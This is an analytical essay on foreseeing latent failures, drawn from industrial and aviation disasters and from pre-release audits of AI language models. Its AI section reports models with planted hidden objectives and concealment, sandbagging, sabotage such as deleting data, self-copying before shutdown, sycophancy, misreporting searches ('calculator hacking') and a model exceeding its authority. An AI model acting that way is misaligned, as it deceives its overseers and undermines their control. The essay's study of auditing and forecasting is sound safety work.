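The last forecast came eight days before the explosion, but anyone who knew the site's history could have made the same forecast in almost any year. In November 2004, managers had shown supervisors photographs of 23 workers killed at the site since 1974, or about 0.77 deaths a year. If the deaths had been independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been about 68%. The actual chance was somewhat lower, because some accidents killed more than one person. The plan also did not predict an explosion that would kill 15.

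Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its survey was the kind of general indicator Reason had asked for, and the site's leaders accepted the findings. The consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Contractors told them about hazards that other plants in the area did not have. These comparisons suggest that Texas City was unusually dangerous, although they rest on the consultants' and contractors' experience rather than a measured sample. In the findings that CSB quotes, the consultants did not single out the unit that exploded.

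People had also found the specific flaws. The vent stack released material straight into the air instead of sending it to a flare to burn. A company standard required the refinery to phase out such stacks, and over 15 years managers turned down several proposals to remove them, mainly because of cost. In early 2002, engineers designing a new flare line asked whether to make it large enough for this unit too. The refinery manager chose the smaller line, which saved $150,000. Before the restart in March 2005, managers also knew that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty.

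BP also had some evidence for ranking the site against other refineries. In 2004 Texas City came 79th out of 82 American refineries for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is not down for maintenance. A regulator who inspected only the four lowest-ranked refineries would have visited Texas City. But a random choice of four would have included it about 5% of the time, and the CSB selected this measure after the explosion from many it could have quoted. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. That rate excluded deaths, and the site had three in 2004.

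### Close encounters over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The gap would have been even smaller further from the shore.

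Controllers in the airport's tower had found this flaw more than a decade earlier. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A working group of controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that section of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Its members recalled that senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never explained to them why nothing changed. They also suggested marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because that term applied to movements on the ground. FAA rules required a review of the chart every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

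The FAA also had a lot of data. The figures below come from Homendy and from *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's data group.

| What the system recorded near the airport | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 18 a year |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
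| Helicopter and airplane within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet of each other, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 65.6 a month |
| Within 500 feet of each other, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | 5.6 a month |

The helicopters' operators knew much less. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade in Washington had no reports of near collisions from its pilots. The airline could see some cockpit warnings but not the radar data on how close aircraft came. The FAA had access to most of the sources, and FlightGlobal reported that Homendy said in March 2025 that the agency could have used the data "any time". One FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers mostly checked whether people had followed the rules and did not class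 any of the events as a near mid-air collision.

Nobody seems to have used these counts to make even a rough forecast, though it was possible. Halving the distance from 1,000 to 500 feet cut the number of encounters by a factor of about 12. If each further halving reduced it by the same factor, a helicopter and an airplane would come within about 60 feet of each other, roughly the length of the helicopter, once in 24 years. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because pilots swerve at the last moment and many of the encounters involved crews who could see each other. But the forecast did not have to be exact to be useful. At $10 million per life, a one-in-24 yearly chance of losing 67 people justifies spending about $28 million a year to remove it, and rerouting the helicopters would probably cost much less.

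The risk may also have been rising. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 encounters within 500 feet in 2024, or about eight a month, compared with a longer-term average of 5.6 a month. The two figures may not be based on the same counting method.

Ranking Washington against other airports would have been harder because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Without one, nobody could say whether 390 a month was unusual. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA adopt a standard definition and publish a database of encounters and their locations. Within Washington's airspace, however, controllers had singled out the place where the aircraft later collided.

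### A loose wire and an unprotected bridge

Early on 26 March 2024, the containership Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six highway workers died. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* attributes the blackout to a signal wire that had come loose because its label was in the wrong place, and the collapse partly to the lack of protection around the bridge. Both were latent conditions, but one was much easier to find than the other.

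| | The wire | The bridge's exposure to ships |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2024 | Probably about ten years | Up to 47 years, though ships had grown |
| How to find it | Check thousands of connections | Do a calculation published in 1991 |
| What fixing it would prevent | Blackouts caused by this wire | Collapses after ship strikes, whatever caused the strike |

Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *Tiny Defect Caused Dali Power Failure That Led to Key Bridge Collapse* reports that the wire's label had probably been misplaced since the ship was built. In NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts*, Homendy compares the search for the wire to hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower. The investigators knew there had been a blackout, but someone inspecting the ship beforehand would have had no reason to start with that wire. Still, the NTSB recommended that the ship's operator use infrared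 cameras to look for bad connections, so a routine search might find the next one.

The calculation for bridges comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO). According to Carrier Management (2025), AASHTO developed it for new bridges after a ship brought down Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge, and recommended it for existing bridges too. Its "Method II" multiplies five numbers, then adds up the results for each pier and type of ship:

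yearly frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships that pass in a year. PA is the chance that a ship goes out of control, PG the chance that such a ship hits the pier, and PC the chance that the hit causes a collapse. PF lowers the result to account for barriers or other protection. Suppose 2,000 ships pass each year, one in 10,000 goes out of control, 5% of those hit a pier, and 30% of hits cause a collapse. Without protection, the frequency is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003 collapses a year, or about one every 330 years.

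Analysts can make this estimate without knowing about a loose wire. They can take PA from records of past accidents, so it covers every reason why a ship might lose control, including flaws that no one has found. An analyst may know roughly how often triggers of a certain kind occur, even if foreseeing local triggers is virtually impossible, as Reason thought.

AASHTO's limit for critical or essential bridges is one collapse in 10,000 years. The NTSB calculated that the Key Bridge's risk was almost 30 times that limit, which is close to the risk in the invented example. At that rate, the chance of a collapse within 47 years would be about 13%, and probably less for the real bridge because earlier ships were smaller. The calculation would have shown that the bridge was far too dangerous, but anyone who forecast that it would survive until 2024 would still have expected to be right.

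The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, never did the calculation. Equipment World's *Loose Wire Triggered Fatal Ship Crash, Collapse of Baltimore’s Key Bridge* quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the authority was "likely unaware" of the risk despite AASHTO's guidance. The authority told CBS News that the collapse was the "sole fault" of the ship and its owners and operators, and that the bridge complied with its federal permits. That may matter in court, but in Hopkins's terms the ship's blackout and the bridge's weakness were both necessary causes, and only the authority could do much about the weakness.

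In March 2025 the NTSB asked the 30 owners of 68 other bridges to do the same calculation. All 68 bridges dated from before AASHTO's guidance and had no current assessment. The owners were to report whether each bridge was above the limit and, if so, to plan short-term and long-term measures to reduce the risk. The NTSB keeps a public summary of their responses. In November 2025 it asked 20 of the owners to consider, among their short-term measures, systems that would stop motorists from driving onto a threatened bridge. This suggests that it did not regard those owners' bridges as cleared.

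The NTSB stressed that the 68 bridges were not certain to collapse. If each had the Key Bridge's risk, ships would destroy about one of them every five years. A few decades of experience would therefore be enough to check the risk estimates for the whole group, but not for a single bridge.

### Why people discount warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, examined 84 official accident reports for his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*. He argued that disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events accumulate that conflict with what people believe about the dangers they face. Nobody notices these events or puts them together until something happens that makes the old beliefs impossible to hold. Turner found that the relevant information was often scattered among several organisations, that officials dismissed complaints from outsiders, and that a more visible problem,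 which he called a decoy, distracted people.

The injury rate at Texas City was a decoy in this sense. Managers put real effort into it, including 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour in 2004, but learned little from it about whether a tower might overflow. Washington fits the point about scattered information, since the Army, the airline and the FAA each held different records. But the controllers there had already connected the information and told their managers, so the incubation period lasted because the managers did not act on it.

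Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian, explained failed warnings differently in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American officials could read Japan's coded diplomatic messages in 1941 and had many signs that war was near. But they also had plausible evidence that Japan would attack elsewhere, and it was easy to see which signs had pointed to Hawaii only after the attack. On this view, more information can make a warning harder to recognise.

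Her account fits the Washington controller well. His display gave an alert when two aircraft seemed likely to collide, but Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The alert was audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and it looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict. He responded to the last one in about six seconds. Noise is a much weaker excuse for the FAA's managers, who had years to examine the data and a specific proposal from the tower.

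The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the same amount of damage seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers mostly followed the organisation's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, but the standard for acceptable risk had shifted.

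The NTSB applied Vaughan's idea to helicopter pilots in Washington. Controllers routinely let pilots who had other aircraft in view keep clear of them by sight. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. The helicopter crew in the accident twice reported the jet in sight, but the recordings indicate that they were unaware of the impending collision. Reporting early had saved time on many earlier flights without causing harm, so nobody had a reason to stop.

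### Warnings that nothing followed

All of this evidence has the usual weakness of accident reports, because nobody counted the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Turner, Wohlstetter, Vaughan, the CSB and the NTSB all started from disasters and looked backwards. Presumably other refineries have written plans that predicted a death, and other airports have rejected controllers' proposals, without an accident following, but nobody publishes long reports about those cases.

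For example, an independent panel examined all five of BP's U.S. refineries and found "material deficiencies" in safety at every one, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. The deficiencies at Texas City might still have been more severe, but an investigator could have written a damning history of any of the five.

Counting the uneventful cases can make a warning look weaker or stronger. At Texas City, the CSB found in five years of records that the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and had stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Both happened on the day of the explosion. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.3 for a high level and a little over 2 for a high level lasting more than an hour. An operator who saw the level go out of range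 had little reason to expect a disaster that day. The repeated high levels were still a good reason to fix the tower, since operators were regularly filling it without knowing how full it was.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's files contained evidence that seal damage was more common in cold weather, but engineers missed the pattern because they left out the flights without damage. On the night before the launch, they debated whether cold weather made the seals more dangerous. They compared only flights with damaged seals, and since some of these had taken place in warm weather, temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found that all four of the coldest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

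### The nuclear regulator's count

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept a systematic record of such uneventful cases since 1979. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, nuclear plants must report certain faults and disturbances, and NRC staff screen every report. For those that might matter, staff calculate how close the plant came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down.

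They use two measures. If something actually happened, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given whatever equipment was broken at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing called on it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In simplified form:

added probability = (yearly risk with the fault − yearly risk without it) × years the fault lasted

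Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally one in 100,000 per year, but three in 100,000 per year when a backup generator is broken. If the generator is broken for 92 days, about a quarter of a year, the added probability is about five in a million.

| NRC category | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 (the threshold can be higher for some disturbances) |
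| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

Broken backup generators are good examples of latent conditions, because a plant doesn't need them until it loses its normal power supply. The NRC listed several among its precursors for 2024. A fault at Susquehanna lasted 96 days, one at North Anna 93 days and one at FitzPatrick 195 days. The NRC graded all three "white", which means an added probability between one in a million and one in 100,000.

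The NRC's programme largely overcomes the objection about uncounted warnings, because it records a fault for what it could have caused, whether or not anything followed. The NRC can compare faults at different plants on the same scale. It also has clear rules for what counts as a precursor, whereas the FAA had no agreed definition of a close encounter. The NRC therefore ranks latent conditions before any of them has led to an accident.

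It is much harder to say how accurate the probabilities are. They come from models of each plant, and accidents are so rare that the record barely helps to check them. If the NRC recorded 1,000 precursors, each with a one in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage, it should expect 0.01 cases of core damage. Having no accidents would fit that estimate, and would fit one ten times higher almost as well. The models also mostly describe equipment, so a manager's habit of postponing inspections affects the result only if it leaves faults that somebody finds and reports.

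### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, discovered the most serious American accident precursor of recent decades. While repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor, they found a large cavity beside it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick, which was not designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water there.

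People at the plant had seen signs of the leak for years. Nuclear engineers knew that boric acid could corrode this kind of steel, and the NRC had warned plants about it in 1988. By 1999, rust particles were clogging the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two. In April 2000, a photograph taken during refuelling showed rust-red deposits on the reactor head. Staff removed some of the deposits but never cleaned and inspected the whole head, and they did not find the flaw that caused them.

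The NRC came close in 2001, although it was worried about a nozzle breaking off, not about acid dissolving the reactor head. After another plant discovered dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC identified the reactors most likely to have the same problem, including Davis-Besse, and asked their operators to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait for the next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

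In a precursor analysis completed about three years after the discovery, the NRC estimated the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000 for the year before the shutdown, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The calculation combined the cavity and the cracked nozzles with weaknesses in the emergency cooling system, which would have had to replace the lost water if the lining had burst. Debris could have blocked the screens through which the system recirculated water, and could have damaged its high-pressure pumps.

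At a risk of six in 1,000, most reactors in this condition (994 of every 1,000) would have got through the year without core damage. If the plant's normal risk was one in 20,000 a year, the flaws made core damage about 120 times as likely, but a forecast that it would not happen would still almost certainly have been right. The NRC could calculate this risk only because workers had uncovered the hole. To do the same in 2000, someone would first have had to clear away the rust-red deposits and inspect the steel underneath.

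## Can flaws in AI models be found, and their failures forecast, before release?

The developer of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can examine it much more easily than the staff at Davis-Besse could examine their reactor. Before release, the developer can run thousands of copies of the model, each in a different situation, and record what they do. This lets it test many possible local triggers of an accident, though Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee them all.

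Flaws in an AI model are harder to see than those in a refinery or a train. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no drawing or manual shows what went wrong. Some flaws appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model might criticise everyone's work fairly except that of one company's employees. This tendency is a latent condition, and its local trigger is a user from that company.

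### Searching for a planted flaw

An alignment audit is a search of an AI model for unwanted goals or behaviour before they cause harm. To test auditors, researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether the auditors can find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high marks by exploiting errors in how its answers were graded, and then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

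People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same puzzle to AI auditors instead. A single auditor solved it in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many auditors raised the success rate to 42%. The auditors might do worse on a new puzzle, because the researchers had also used this one while developing them.

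A single puzzle is weak evidence about audits in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each examination. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

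An auditor that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied fragments of text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Some tools revealed flaws that ordinary conversation almost never did. One planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

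More information did not always help, which fits Wohlstetter's account of signals and noise. Auditors who received summaries of 50 suspicious conversations did slightly worse than those who only chatted with the model (30.9%). They pursued suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed flaws they would otherwise have found. In other cases an auditor had a good clue but didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool that examines a model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the auditors then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

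### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound model. Allowing ten guesses also hides false alarms, since an audit could succeed with nine wrong guesses. Two other experiments included sound models, and their results differed sharply.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners searched five models for "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a test than the model could. Two of the models did this. The other three were decoys with harmless oddities, such as switching languages. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and accused all three decoys, so a model they accused was, if anything, less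 likely to be sandbagging than one they cleared. When they were allowed to retrain the models as a test, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two.

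The automated auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. The human researcher found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

The main difference between the two experiments is probably that the saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas one team in the sandbagging game was trying to fool the other. Both experiments were also very small. An auditor who wrongly accuses 30% of sound models would still clear both sound models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment about half the time.

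### How closely do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

When researchers plant a flaw in an AI model, they know what there is to find, so they can count misses as well as successes. Accident researchers have no equivalent and can only estimate how many flaws a hazard analysis missed. The success rate for planted flaws depends on whether they are as hard to find as natural ones.

How often auditors find a planted flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the flawed behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of training models not to admit to the behaviour. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two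 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted racial or gender bias in medical questions. Auditors who could only converse with a model were much more successful when it mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

Nobody knows which of these models' flaws a natural flaw would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues think the flaws they planted may be too easy to find, because short, narrow extra training leaves traces that the main training might not. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out that planted flaws may instead be too hard to find, because a model that developed a flaw by accident might reveal it in its reasoning.

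Even when a behaviour has been deliberately planted in a model, the model may not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The original model was Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the one used for the main *AuditBench* results, so the failures don't necessarily affect those results. But where a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who fails to find it has not missed much.

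Audits of ordinary models avoid the problem of realism, but there is no complete list of flaws to check their results against. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's automated auditor found that two copies of the model left to talk to each other often ended up expressing spiritual bliss, a tendency nobody had planted. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind project, put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases came from overeagerness to reach a goal or play a role. Such findings show that audits can discover natural flaws, but not what share of those flaws they find. Developers could roughly estimate that share by having two teams audit the same model separately and applying the capture–recapture method to their lists.

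A clean test result can also mislead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero, but in the transcripts that the researchers reviewed, these models had not inferred that the shutdown would interrupt their work. The scenario therefore did not test whether they would copy themselves to avoid the interruption. A more capable model might make that inference, and the zero scores are not evidence of what it would then do.

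### A result that researchers did not expect

Auditors are more likely to search for a flaw if they can imagine it. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others gave a language model extra training on code with security holes. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. His team had also run what he called "a little survey", asking people to predict the outcome without telling them that the team already had a surprising one. The respondents did not expect it. Asking people before they know the result gives much better evidence about foresight than asking them afterwards, because it avoids hindsight bias.

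But the survey can't show how often experts fail to foresee such flaws. Researchers have little reason to survey experts about a result that surprised nobody, so published surveys of this kind will tend to concern surprises. Accident reports have a similar weakness. A fair test would be to ask experts to predict the results of, say, 50 planned experiments and count how many they got wrong.

Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment is hard to characterise even in hindsight. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. The length of the answers in the training examples largely explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could make models misaligned and well behaved again in repeated cycles. *Not All Misalignment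 Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An accurate forecast of the overall rate could therefore give little idea of what a model would do.

The discovery did give researchers something to look for. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI judge rates a set of training data before anyone trains a model on it. The judge considers, among other things, whether the data teach a coherent bad character, whether the bad behaviour looks intentional, and whether it reflects a broad attitude such as disregard for the truth. These are general indicators of the kind Reason wanted. Since they come from experiments on emergent misalignment, they may help researchers anticipate more cases of it but not other kinds of unexpected failure. Researchers can check how well the indicators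 work much faster than Reason could have, because they can train a model on each dataset and see how it behaves.

### From a thousand queries to a million

Finding a flaw doesn't show how often it will cause trouble. A developer might test a model on a thousand dangerous requests, see it refuse them all, and then release it to users who send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the smaller test to estimate the risk at the larger scale.

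Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. If someone sends the same request 10,000 times, the model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Each request therefore has its own probability of producing the harmful answer, even if a single try shows only a refusal. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Collect some hundreds of requests of the type that users are expected to send.
2. Estimate each request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour. Researchers can send the request many times and count, or, for one exact answer, calculate the probability from the model's probabilities for each successive word.
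3. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities, because most of the risk often comes from the worst few.
4. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. To illustrate the conversion in step 4 with invented numbers, suppose the worst request in a typical 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of success, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 4 means that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

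| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the worst request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who saw only refusals in the test would learn from the last row that somebody will probably find a request that gets the harmful answer about once in 15 tries. Even if nobody finds such a request, small probabilities add up. If 100,000 users each send a request with a one-in-100,000 chance of getting the harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 63%.

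Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce such instructions, then measured the true probability. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Some errors were far larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled requests instead of only the worst ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

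Under the repair rule, a 50-fold error in p matters only when the decision is fairly close. The method is too imprecise for those decisions, partly because the line depends on only ten requests.

Like the rough estimate of collisions over the Potomac, the method extends a pattern beyond the data and can fail if the pattern changes. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample. A service that handles billions of requests would need forecasts for a deployment a million or more times larger. They also assumed users would send the same mix of requests as the testers, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

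### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has compared its forecasts of its models' misbehaviour with what the models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, removed the last reply from real conversations with an older model and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checked the new replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rate of each as their forecast. After the release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

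Some of the results for GPT-5.4 appear below, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast was closer to the truth than the older model's rate in the first three rows, but in the last three, assuming no change from the older model would have been more accurate. In the full results, the forecast beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better.

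The forecasts were more useful for large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulations predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while OpenAI's older method, a set of prompts that had made previous models misbehave, predicted seven (54%). Developers care most about large changes, but they don't know beforehand which categories will have them.

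Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, but a high correlation is easy to get here because harassment is many times as common as extremism in every model. Even last year's figures would correlate strongly with this year's. A harder test is whether the predictions are more accurate than assuming that rates stay the same.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. They made that estimate after the results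 were in, so the next release will be a better test of it. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the release did not significantly beat either of the methods they were compared with.

Williams and colleagues say that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But they already knew about the problem when they ran the audit. The same weakness applies to Suokas and Pyy's judgements of which factors a hazard analysis would have found.

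Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Testing a model on real users' messages largely avoids this problem, but a simulation is harder to build for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code the agent was working on and records of past responses. A judge model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

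Despite their errors, these forecasts can be checked against what happens soon after release, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimates of core damage. Calculator hacking appeared about 250 times in the roughly 700,000 replies sampled after the release, which was often enough for the researchers to tell within weeks that the forecast was wrong. Forecasts of very rare failures can't be checked this way. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

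Outside auditors have less data. OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and calculated that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This is the 3 ÷ N rule that Hedlund used for accidents. At a rate of 0.003%, a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce the behaviour 30,000 times a day. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

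### One flaw missed and one caught

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its usual evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the model, but that some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

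The flaw was probably not hard to find. The auditors in *AuditBench* reliably discovered planted flattery just by chatting with the model. OpenAI's testers had noticed something too, so the company failed partly by giving the problem too low a priority. The need for a flattery test is clearer now than it was in early 2025, when flattery was one of many possible faults. A vague feeling that something is off also gives managers less to act on than an instructor's letter about a pedal.

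In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI tested for the flaw and thought it serious enough to stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. However, the incidents of that summer had given the company a strong reason to look for the flaw.

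Because OpenAI didn't release the model, nobody can compare the test results with what would have happened after release. But unlike an employer who has repaired a dangerous machine, OpenAI can keep a copy with the flaw, run it in simulated jobs and count how often it exceeds its authority.

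## Were the conditions behind the AI incidents of 2026 known beforehand?

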